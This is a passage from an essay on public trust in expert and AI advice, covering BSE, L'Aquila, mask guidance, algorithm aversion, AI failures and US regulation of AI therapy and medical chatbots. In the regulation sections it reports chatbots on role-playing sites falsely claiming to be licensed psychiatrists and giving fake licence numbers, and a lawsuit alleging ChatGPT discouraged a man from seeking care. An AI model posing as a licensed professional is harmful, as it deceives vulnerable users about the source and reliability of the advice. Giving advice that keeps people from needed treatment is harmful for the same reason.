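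Britain gave responsibility for food safety to a new body, the Food Standards Agency, in April 2000. By early 2002, 71% of consumers had heard of it and about 80% of those trusted it, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002). The agency's surveys showed that concern about BSE fell from 61% in 2000 to 45% in 2002 (Just Food, *UK consumer concern over food safety declines*). The ministry previously responsible never ran a comparable survey, so nobody can say whether trust returned to its old level.

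*Trust in Food in Europe* (2003) surveyed six countries. The British had the most trust in food but were more sceptical about public authorities, according to innovations-report's article *Europeans’ trust in food highest for fruits and vegetables*. The article credits the reforms after BSE for the trust in food, which is plausible, although a single survey can't establish it.

### The L'Aquila earthquake

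By March 2009, months of small tremors had alarmed the Italian city of L'Aquila, and a technician was predicting a major earthquake from radon gas measurements, a method seismologists consider unreliable. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, sent a panel of experts, the Major Risks Commission, to meet there on 31 March. Before the meeting, his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, gave a television interview. The public heard that there was "no danger" because the small shocks were relieving seismic pressure, according to DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial*. On 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

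According to the meeting's minutes, one of the experts, Enzo Boschi, said that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that he could not rule it out. This was reasonable. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), the report of an international commission that the Italian government set up after the disaster, explains that tremors can make a large earthquake hundreds of times more likely and still leave the chance below 1% on a given day. An expert who answers "unlikely" in such conditions will nearly always be right, and being wrong once does not prove that she judged badly.

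"No danger" was a different claim, and the reason given for it, that small shocks drain energy, was false. A run of small shocks makes a large one slightly more likely. The claim also affected what people did. *Il terremoto dell'Aquila e il processo alla Commissione Grandi Rischi* (Ciccozzi, 2014) describes a local custom of leaving the house after a strong shock. Two strong shocks came before the fatal one, and some people who had accepted the "energy drain" idea stayed indoors and died. Nobody can know how many of them would otherwise have gone outside. But a night outdoors is such a small hardship compared with dying that even a 1% risk could justify it.

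Prosecutors charged seven men with manslaughter. The charge concerned how they had communicated the risk of an earthquake, according to Scientific American's *Italian Seismologists on Trial*, although many scientists thought they were on trial for failing to predict it. The court convicted all seven in October 2012 and gave them six years in prison. The judge, Marco Billi, wrote that they had taken part uncritically in a "media operation" ordered by Bertolaso, according to Physics World. In 2014, an appeal court cleared the six experts and cut the sentence of the seventh man, De Bernardinis, to two years. INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court* records that the Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals in November 2015, and Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that it upheld De Bernardinis's conviction.

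Etienne and Palermo (2012), in *The L'Aquila earthquake case is not "science on trial"*, argue that Italian officials had sometimes played down risks because they faced few consequences for doing so. AFP's *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case* (2014) quotes the writer David Wolman, who sided with the scientists, as saying that a scientist who hears "improbable" remembers that rare events happen, while other people take it to mean "it ain't gonna happen". If he is right, even the experts' careful wording would have reassured people too much, and a numerical probability would have been safer.

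No survey seems to have measured local people's trust in the commission before and after the earthquake. The effect on the experts is better documented. According to the geologist interviewed in Scienza in rete's *Italian geologist reflects on tragedy of 2009 earthquake*, Italy reorganised the commission, and many seismologists changed how they communicate their findings, partly out of fear. This is a drawback of punishing advisers, because a frightened expert may say nothing useful.

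In both countries, experts expressed some doubt, and officials removed it before the advice reached the public. Kasneci and Kasneci call a similar problem with AI "uncertainty laundering", where people turn weakly supported output into a polished document that no longer shows the original doubt. A civil servant who pastes a chatbot's hedged answer into a briefing and deletes the hedges would repeat what British officials did with Southwood's report.

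### Masks in the pandemic

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public, and that health workers needed them. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended cloth face coverings for everyone. The World Health Organization changed its advice in June.

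It is still not entirely clear how wrong the first advice on masks was. *Impact of Community Masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) reported a trial in Bangladeshi villages in which handing out and promoting surgical masks cut symptomatic infections by about 11%. The effect of cloth masks was uncertain. *Physical Interventions to Interrupt or Reduce the Spread of Respiratory Viruses* (Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues, 2023) pooled trials and concluded that masks in the community probably made little or no difference. The editor-in-chief of Cochrane, which published the review, then explained that the results were inconclusive and did not show that masks don't work.

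Adams could have said that the evidence was weak and that hospitals needed the masks more. Both statements would have been consistent with the later advice. Officials also overstated the protection masks gave. In September 2020 the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, told the Senate that a mask might protect him more reliably than a vaccine.

Americans' trust in scientists held steady just after the CDC reversed its advice on masks, then fell over the next three years. Pew Research Center found that 87% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in late April 2020, weeks after the reversal, compared with 86% in January 2019. The figure fell to 84% in November 2020, 77% in December 2021 and 73% in October 2023. Pew's *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (2024) reported a slight recovery to 76% by late 2024. The decline was much steeper among Republicans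 than among Democrats. Mask advice may have contributed to it, but so may school closures, vaccine mandates and the politics around all of them.

*Trust in US Federal, State, and Local Public Health Agencies During COVID-19* (SteelFisher, Findling and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 4,208 Americans about why they did or did not trust the agencies. People with less trust mostly thought that the agencies' recommendations were inconsistent or politically influenced. People with a great deal of trust more often said that the advice was clear and based on science than that the agencies had controlled the virus, which few gave as a reason. These self-reported reasons may be rationalisations, but they suggest that a change of advice does more damage to trust when it looks unexplained or political.

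### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Admitting uncertainty about a figure seems to reduce public trust less than officials often fear. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 participants, one of which used a real story on the BBC News website. Some people read a bare figure, such as a number of unemployed people, and others read it with a range or a verbal warning that it might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the warning was in words rather than a numerical range.

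In *Model Uncertainty, Political Contestation, and Public Trust in Science*, Kreps and Kriner (2020) found a larger negative effect in some cases. They ran five experiments on COVID-19 projections with more than 6,000 Americans. Emphasising uncertainty sometimes reduced trust, and playing it down could raise support for policies based on the projections. But when participants learned that a projection had changed, the gain in support shrank, and trust in science could fall.

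Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested the same sequence with vaccines in *The Negative Consequences of Failing to Communicate Uncertainties During a Pandemic*. UK adults read a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine, worded in either certain or uncertain terms. They then read information that conflicted with it. The conflicting information did more damage among those who had read the certain version.

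An adviser who claims certainty can gain some trust at first, but she loses more if she turns out to be wrong. A politician who needs people to act this week may still find that tempting, but a public agency that will be giving advice for decades should usually give a range.

Another reason to state uncertainty is that it helps people make better decisions. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc had people decide each night whether to treat roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a forecast temperature, and they trusted the forecast more. Unlike readers of a single news story, these participants learned the actual weather after each decision, as users of a forecast normally do.

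### Whether people lose trust faster than they gain it

Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust builds slowly but can be lost instantly. He gave 103 students 45 imaginary news events about a nuclear power plant, some good and some bad, and asked how much each would change their trust in the plant's managers. The bad events had much larger effects. The only good event with a strong effect was the creation of a local board with the legal power to shut the plant down.

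The earlier arithmetic gives the same pattern without any bias. After one error, the adviser is 63% likely to be poor. Each right answer then lowers that chance only slightly, because even a poor adviser gets 70% of answers right. It takes eight right answers in a row to bring the chance back to about 10%, where it started. If good advisers rarely make mistakes, one mistake is much stronger evidence than one success, and a reasonable person will lose trust faster than she regains it.

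Slovic's students rated imaginary events at a plant they had no experience of. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked British people about genetically modified food and again found that bad news had more effect than good news on average. But people tended to interpret events in line with what they already believed, so bad news about the technology had less effect on those who favoured it. Trust in a familiar adviser may therefore be harder to lose than Slovic's phrase suggests, and distrust may also be hard to change.

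Trust in institutions also changes for reasons that have little to do with their advice. Trust in the Food Standards Agency, which Britain set up after BSE, fell from 78% to 69% between late 2022 and mid-2023, although there was no food scandal to explain the drop. The agency's *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System* links the fall to extensive news coverage of misconduct elsewhere in government. Most people who stopped trusting the agency said they neither trusted nor distrusted it. This matters because distrust is more likely than low trust to change what people do.

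Trust can also rise fairly quickly. Gallup's *Mad Cow Scare Fails to Spook Americans* reported that in July 2004, 31% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in their government's ability to keep food safe, up from 19% two years earlier, even though BSE had since been found in the United States. No official had staked the government's credibility on the claim that this was impossible, and nobody in the country had fallen ill from American beef.

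### After an algorithm errs

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" in a paper of that name. In one task, participants used application data to predict how well MBA students would do. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes more accurately. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's later predictions or a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

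This aversion has a reasonable basis, since a program that gets one kind of case wrong may keep doing so, whereas a person might learn from the mistake. But these participants could compare the two records directly, and many still chose the worse one and lost money.

People can be averse to an algorithm without disliking advice from machines in general. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2021) helps to reconcile this finding with algorithm aversion. Participants showed no aversion at first, but began to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Evidence that it was improving helped to restore their reliance.

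Dietvorst and his colleagues proposed another remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). People were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Overruling a more accurate adviser usually makes the result worse, so a tight limit on adjustments is a sensible compromise that gives users some sense of control and keeps most of the model's accuracy.

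An AI's stated confidence affects how much trust it loses after an error, as a human expert's does. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI Under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed participants how confident an AI was in its answers and had them bet on whether those answers were right. A few confident wrong answers damaged trust, which recovered very slowly, and made participants' bets worse. Correct answers given with low confidence also did harm, but of a different kind.

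People in all these experiments found out which answers were wrong, but chatbot users often don't. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study learned to distrust a bad AI only when they saw the correct answers. So people in experiments can rely on advice too little or too much, depending largely on whether they can see the mistakes.

### Three public AI failures

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte Australia delivered a report on the computer system that penalises welfare claimants who fail to meet their obligations. The Australian government had paid about A$440,000 for it. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a colleague of his. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed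 the use of GPT-4o, the Associated Press reported that October. The department that commissioned the report said its substance and recommendations had not changed.

That defence is only partly convincing. The recommendations may well be sound, but a footnote is a claim that somebody consulted a source. One invented book is strong evidence that nobody checked that reference, and makes it more likely that nobody checked the others. In terms of the two models, the error reveals what kind of adviser made it. It also lowers trust in the firm more than in the language model, because most people already knew that language models sometimes invent references.

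NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the US elections that November. In October, 14% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used an interface meant for developers. The nonprofit says it got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers.

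Here the testers counted the chatbots' errors, so nobody has to judge them from a single mistake. Even a one-in-ten error rate is far too high for a voter who would lose her vote by going to the wrong place, when an election office's website will give her the answer in a minute. But the same chatbots aren't necessarily wrong as often on other subjects. Polling places and deadlines change from one election to the next, so a model that relies on old text will do badly on them.

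OpenAI's error had a much smaller effect. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, and the next day it withdrew three (0.4%) because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. That share could rise, because mathematicians will take far longer than a day to read the rest. However, about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, as the Xena Project (2026) noted in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, and readers can rely on those without trusting the model or OpenAI.

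A quick withdrawal also counts slightly in an adviser's favour, because it is evidence that somebody is looking for mistakes and will admit them. Deloitte corrected its report only after an outsider complained. If people punished every correction as heavily as a hidden error, advisers would have less reason to correct their mistakes.

### Why people keep using AI that makes mistakes

Chatbot use in the United States has kept growing since 2024 despite frequent news of chatbots' errors. Some of this growth is sensible, because a person can use a source she doesn't fully trust if its answers are usually good and she can check the important ones. Many users would otherwise get no advice at all. And a voter who has read about the election test still has little reason to stop asking a chatbot for recipes.

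Chatbots also change quickly. A new model isn't always better than the one it replaces, but the old model's mistakes are weaker evidence about the new one, just as the failures of Britain's agriculture ministry were weak evidence about the agency that replaced it.

A more worrying explanation is that users don't notice most of the errors. Kasneci and Kasneci call the result "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have good reason to. Each answer that seems fine increases their reliance a little, and serious failures may be too rare to bring it back down. Kasneci and Kasneci offer no new data for this hypothesis, but it is plausible.

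Suppose the poor adviser from the earlier example, who is wrong 30% of the time, is a chatbot whose user notices only one error in ten. About six of its first 20 answers will be wrong, but the chance that she notices no errors is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. If she noticed every error, the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a thousand. So if she sees no errors in 20 answers and believes she would have caught any, she will become almost certain that the chatbot is good. If she knew how few errors she catches, her estimate of the chance that it is poor would only fall from 10% to about 6%.

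Continued use is therefore poor evidence that people have weighed the errors and found them acceptable. Some have. Others have not seen them.

### Whether AI weakens trust in human experts

Trust in American doctors has fallen, but much of the fall came too early for chatbots to have caused it. In Gallup's annual poll, the share of Americans who rated doctors' honesty and ethics highly fell from 77% in 2020 to 62% in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and to 53% by 2024. Chatbots could have contributed to the decline after 2022, though it looks like a continuation of the same trend.

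Patients may also think less of a doctor who uses AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,276 US adults fictional advertisements for family doctors. Participants rated a doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if the advertisement mentioned AI, even when the doctor used it only for administration. An advertisement gives people little to judge a doctor by, and they may care less about AI use once they know the doctor. Still, the result gives professionals a reason to keep quiet about using AI, which can backfire badly, as the Deloitte case shows.

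Surveys on whether people now prefer AI to professionals deserve caution when they are published by companies that sell AI products or advice about trust. The company usually chooses the questions and decides which answers to publicise, and "Would you trust an AI's diagnosis?" does not measure what people do when they are ill. In practice, far more Americans still get health information from professionals than from AI. Even an honest trust score does not measure whether the trust is deserved. The Food Standards Agency points to the barometer published by Edelman, a public relations firm, in which institutions in China and India rank as highly trusted although both countries score badly on measures of corruption.

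A single striking story can distort how someone compares chatbots with doctors. Suppose the blood test shows that the woman with the rash does have lupus. She will remember that the chatbot was right and her doctor was wrong, and she may tell her friends. But if chatbots suggest lupus to a hundred people with a passing virus, few of them will tell anyone that their doctor was right. She still has some reason to take the chatbot more seriously next time. She should trust her doctor only slightly less if he said that a virus was likely and asked her to come back if the rash persisted, but her trust should fall further if he told her there was nothing to worry about.

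## What the law should require of AI offered as an expert

Legislators can decide four things about a chatbot, though not how much people trust it: what its maker may claim about it, whether it may give certain kinds of advice, what evidence its maker must produce first, and who pays if the advice does harm. American states and courts tried all four in 2026, and each approach rests on a different assumption about users.

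### Claiming a licence

The mildest rule forbids an AI from posing as a licensed professional. Its premise is that people can decide for themselves how far to rely on advice, as long as nobody deceives them about its source.

Pennsylvania is trying to enforce such a rule against Character.AI, a site where users create characters for others to chat with. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and picked a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, Emilie said yes and gave a false licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about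 45,500 times.

Pennsylvania sued on 1 May 2026, and the Shapiro Administration announced that it was seeking a preliminary injunction. The complaint relies on the state's Medical Practice Act, under which the state doesn't have to show that anybody was harmed. It doesn't rely on any new AI statute, as Brown points out in *No AI Law, No Problem*.

The state may therefore win without showing that anyone believed Emilie. Many visitors to a role-playing site presumably know that its psychiatrists are fictional, and Character.AI displays notices that its characters aren't real people. The company also says that users create the characters. Pennsylvania argues that the company itself practises medicine unlawfully by letting a character claim to be a doctor while talking to the public.

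White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI*, describes a similar test by the news organisation Spotlight PA, in which bots on five other companion and role-playing sites gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. The Replika bot first declined to give advice and suggested seeing a healthcare provider. It gave a number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. "Dr. Jenna", on the site Talkie, was a ready-made character with more than 37,000 "connectors". The second case is more worrying because people who come across Dr. Jenna, unlike those who tell a bot to be a doctor, may not know that they aren't talking to one.

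Since January 2026, California's AB 489 has forbidden AI companies to use any term, letter or phrase, in advertising or in the system itself, that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice. A chatbot that called itself "Dr." could therefore break the law without mentioning a licence.

Rules like these are easy to justify. A licence is one of the few signs of expertise a novice can use, as Goldman argued, and honest developers lose nothing if the law protects it. But the rules do little for most users. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in Spotlight PA's test, and the chatbot that suggested lupus to the woman with the rash never claimed to be a doctor. In Musso and Kappes's experiments, people knew when their adviser was an AI, and its advice still influenced them about as much as a person's did.

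### What the seven "bans" on AI therapy prohibit

A stricter approach is to ban AI from a service. This assumes that some people can't protect themselves even when they know they are talking to a machine. Vermont's purpose clause, for example, mentions the risk of suicide.

Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The statutes differ much more than the headline suggests:

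| State | What the law forbids companies to do | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offer therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | August 2025 |
| Maine | Much the same, with an exception for approved research | July 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Much the same, with exceptions for research and for AI tools cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | June 2026 or January 2027 |
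| Vermont | Offer mental health services unless a professional provides them or they are part of an approved study | June 2026 |
| Nevada | Offer AI specifically programmed to provide mental health care, or claim that an AI can provide it | July 2025 |
| Colorado | Claim that an AI provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a professional | August 2026 |
| Tennessee | Claim that an AI is, or can act as, a mental health professional | July 2026 |

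The effective date of Rhode Island's law is uncertain. According to its text, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) takes effect on passage, but *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists the date as 1 January 2027.

Only the first four laws in the table forbid companies from offering AI therapy in general. Tennessee's law is less than a page long and covers only what developers advertise or represent to the public (LexBlog, 2026), though it lets individuals sue. Idaho has passed a similar law, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*, but isn't on Ruder's list.

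Colorado's bill originally banned anyone but a regulated professional from offering psychotherapy to the public, according to the summary printed in the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* (2026). The enacted law, as summarised in the Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), does not include that ban. It restricts therapists more than companies. A therapist may not let an AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients unless she takes part in real time, and she must approve any treatment plan it drafts.

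It is unclear how far even the broad bans apply to general-purpose chatbots. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) counts reassurance and empathy in response to distress as "therapeutic communication", but only if the interaction is intended to diagnose, treat or support recovery. Somebody who tells ChatGPT about a panic attack may get this kind of reassurance, but OpenAI could argue that it intended to provide a general assistant. Nevada's law, as quoted in NASW Nevada's guide for social workers, *AI regulation in Nevada*, covers only systems "specifically programmed" to provide care.

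These laws therefore place tighter limits on a company that builds a therapy chatbot and describes it honestly than on one whose general chatbot people use for therapy. This is odd, because the specialised company is more likely to have tested its product on patients.

### People who can't reach a professional

The main argument against bans is that many people who use AI for therapy have no therapist to go to instead. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warns in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that Nevada may be denying residents a safe and effective new treatment.

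Effectiveness depends on the system. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave about half of 210 adults access to Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression and anxiety had fallen more in the Therabot group. It is easy to do better than a waiting list, but that is the relevant comparison for people who would otherwise get no treatment. Staff monitored the chatbot's messages and contacted participants when something went wrong, so the trial doesn't show that the chatbot would be safe without supervision.

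A ban helps users who would otherwise see a professional and harms those who would otherwise get no help, provided the chatbot is better than nothing. Let *P*, *C* and *N* be the chance of a good outcome with a professional, with the chatbot and with no help, and let *f* be the share of the chatbot's users who would see a professional if it disappeared. The ban does more good than harm if

*f* × (*P* − *C*) > (1 − *f*) × (*C* − *N*)

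Suppose the chances are 90% with a professional, 70% with a chatbot and 60% with neither. The ban then raises the chance by 20 points for users who would go to a professional instead and lowers it by 10 points for the rest, so it is worthwhile only if the first group makes up more than a third of users. This leaves out people who use a chatbot alongside a professional, as most of those in the JUSTICE survey of legal disputes did.

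The argument from access can thus succeed even if a chatbot is worse than a therapist or a doctor, but only if *C* is higher than *N*. Advocates sometimes take this for granted. In Bean and colleagues' trial, having a chatbot didn't help people choose the right course of action. If that were true of real patients using current models, a ban wouldn't make them any worse at choosing.

So the access argument is much stronger for a system with trial results than for one without. Rhode Island's exemption for cleared tools takes account of this. Vermont allows such tools only if a mental health professional prescribes or recommends them, which doesn't help people who can't get an appointment.

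Some states regulate mental health chatbots without banning them. Utah permits them if they disclose that they are AI. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* describes a Nebraska law that likewise requires conversational AI to disclose that it isn't human, and bars it from presenting itself as professional care.

### Evidence before use

Medicines regulators assess whether a drug is safe so that patients don't have to. Applying the same approach to AI means assuming that users can't judge the quality of its advice, and having somebody better equipped judge it before the product goes on sale. This delays release, which matters a lot when developers replace their models every few months.

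The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, but a 2016 law exempts some software for health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them. The FDA relaxed its 2022 guidance in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

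This exemption relies on the doctor's review in place of the regulator's, and the evidence that doctors can fill that role is poor. In Chanda and colleagues' study, dermatology doctors could read the passages that the AI cited, yet fewer answers were right after their review than before it. Being able to check the basis of a recommendation doesn't ensure that doctors check it well. The FDA could ask makers who rely on the exemption to show that doctors do better with the software than without it and catch a reasonable share of its errors.

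Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for this exemption. But a general-purpose chatbot may not count as a device at all, because its maker doesn't say it is for diagnosis. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such a disclaimer may do more to keep a product outside the device rules than to change how people use it.

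The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight as well as testing. Article 14 requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to interpret the output, override it, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Other articles require developers to state how accurate the system is, and require organisations using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits and helping judges apply the law.

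In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices.

The delay gives the EU time to fix a weakness in Article 14: being aware of automation bias doesn't prevent it. Wrong advice misled the doctors in the Pakistan trial despite their training. A better rule would require organisations to test whether their overseers improve on the AI's answers, and to change the arrangement if the overseers make the results worse, even if that means fewer reviews.

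### Utah's prescription trial

Utah has gone further than most places in letting an AI act alone. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules for a company that agrees to conditions. In January 2026 it announced a 12-month trial in which an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic illnesses. The system covers about 190 common drugs and excludes addictive painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor's approval.

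Renewing prescriptions is a sensible task to give AI. A doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and refusing to let AI renew it would also carry risks, because the patient may come to harm if she runs out while waiting for an appointment.

If doctors found no serious errors in the 250 reviews, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. Reviewing 250 cases is a better way to detect a system that fails often than to prove that one is safe, so Utah also needs to keep checking a random sample and record what happens to patients afterwards.

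Even so, a trial like this produces a count of errors in real use, which neither a ban nor an unregulated launch would. Other states could use that count to decide whether to allow the same service, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether an AI should make the original diagnosis.

### Leaving harm to the courts

Legislators could also leave AI advice unregulated and let injured users sue. The state then wouldn't have to predict which systems are dangerous, but this approach depends on users or their families realising that bad advice caused the harm and being able to prove it.

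Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court on 22 July 2026. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that he alleges ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a near-fatal pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. He accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and putting profit and user engagement before safety. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* adds that, by his account, the advice often came with spiritual guidance.

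CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports a second suit, alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. Neither report describes a court ruling on the plaintiffs' claims.

To win damages, someone in Winters's position would normally have to show that the chatbot's answers kept him from getting care and that earlier care would have prevented the injury. A saved conversation helps with the first part because it records the chatbot's replies and everything the user told it, whereas a doctor's casual reassurance over the phone may leave no record.

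Many injured users will never sue the developer, because they don't know that the advice was wrong or can't afford a lawyer. Suppose an error causes 100,000 in damage and one victim in 20 recovers that amount. The developer then expects to pay 5,000 per error, so it has no financial reason to spend 20,000 to prevent one. Fines or public enforcement can restore some of that incentive.

Liability can also make a developer too cautious. The company may have to pay when its chatbot wrongly tells someone to stay at home, but it gets no reward when the chatbot spots an embolism that the user mistook for a pulled muscle. Its safest policy might be to tell everybody to see a doctor. That would be useless to people who can't get to one, and it would make the warning easier to miss for those who need it most.

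Another problem with the accusation of unlicensed practice is that licensing laws regulate who gives advice, not how good it is. If a court held that ChatGPT practises medicine whenever it discusses a user's symptoms, its correct answers would be as unlawful as its wrong ones, and the effect would be close to a ban. A negligence claim fits the harm better because it depends on whether the developer took reasonable care. Courts could then consider how the developer had tested its model, what it knew about the model's errors and whether a cheap safeguard would have prevented the injury.

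### Whether disclaimers protect anyone

Several of these laws rely on disclosures to users. Under Colorado's act, a self-help tool isn't deceptive if it doesn't diagnose or treat mental disorders and clearly states that it isn't a substitute for clinical care. Companies like disclaimers because they are cheap and may help in court.

Users mostly seem to ignore warnings and disclosures. They ignored the warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment, and they ignored the disclosure of the bank's interest in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues. Both experiments tested single decisions, and a warning that appears on every answer for months will probably have even less effect.

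Disclaimers within answers have also become rare. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put medical questions to successive generations of language models. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. This decline may matter less than it seems, because such warnings have little effect and users couldn't tell which answers to doubt if good and bad ones carried the same disclaimer.

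Warnings that vary with the answer are more promising, provided that answers worded as uncertain are in fact less reliable. Steyvers and colleagues found that people heed such wording, and Liao and Sundar's verification button helped those who clicked it.

The law could require a company to test any warning it wants to count as a safeguard. The company would show some users right and wrong answers with the warning, and other users the same answers without it. The warning would count only if it reduced the number of wrong answers people followed by much more than the number of right ones. On present evidence, a standard disclaimer at the bottom of the screen would fail. The company should still tell users they are talking to an AI, since they are entitled to know, but that shouldn't excuse it from liability for bad advice.

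### The gap around general-purpose chatbots

Most of these rules wouldn't help the woman with the rash. Her chatbot doesn't claim to be licensed, and lupus isn't a mental health condition. The chatbot's maker can say that the product isn't meant for diagnosis, so the FDA may never examine it. She could sue, but only after she had been harmed. Yet far more Americans ask chatbots about their symptoms than are likely to consult a chatbot posing as a psychiatrist on a role-playing site.

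This gap exists because legal requirements depend mainly on what a company says its product is for, when it would be better to base them on what people use it for. A large developer can estimate how many medical or legal questions its chatbot receives each week. Above some number, the law could require the developer to pay for independent tests of how often real users reach the right decision with the chatbot's help, and to publish the results for each kind of question. The tests would have to include people describing their own problems, because exam scores and simulated patients did not predict how users did in Bean and colleagues' trial. The developer would repeat the tests when it released a substantially different model.

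Under this duty, people could keep using a chatbot while the tests were running. If the tests showed that users did worse with the chatbot than without it on, say, chest pain, a regulator could require the developer to fix the problem or stop the chatbot from advising on that topic, without restricting the rest of the service. Bans and prior approval would still make sense for a few uses where an error could kill someone quickly and nobody would notice in time, or where an AI acts without anyone's agreement, such as by issuing a prescription.

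A small company might not be able to afford testing with real users, which is a reason to set the threshold high. The rule wouldn't cover models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developers can't see what users ask the models.

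## When courts and agencies should accept AI expert opinions

A judge deciding whether a jury may hear an expert has to assess whether the expert's method is reliable enough, not whether the expert is right. American courts worked out how to do this for human witnesses long before AI, and much of their approach also applies to AI.

### The test for human experts

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court ended the requirement that a scientific method be generally accepted in its field. Since then, federal judges have had to assess an expert's method themselves. They can consider whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, whether there are standards for using it and whether it is generally accepted.

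Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the test. The witness must have relevant knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party calling her must also show that, more likely than not, her testimony

- will help the judge or jury
- rests on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- applies those methods reliably to the case.

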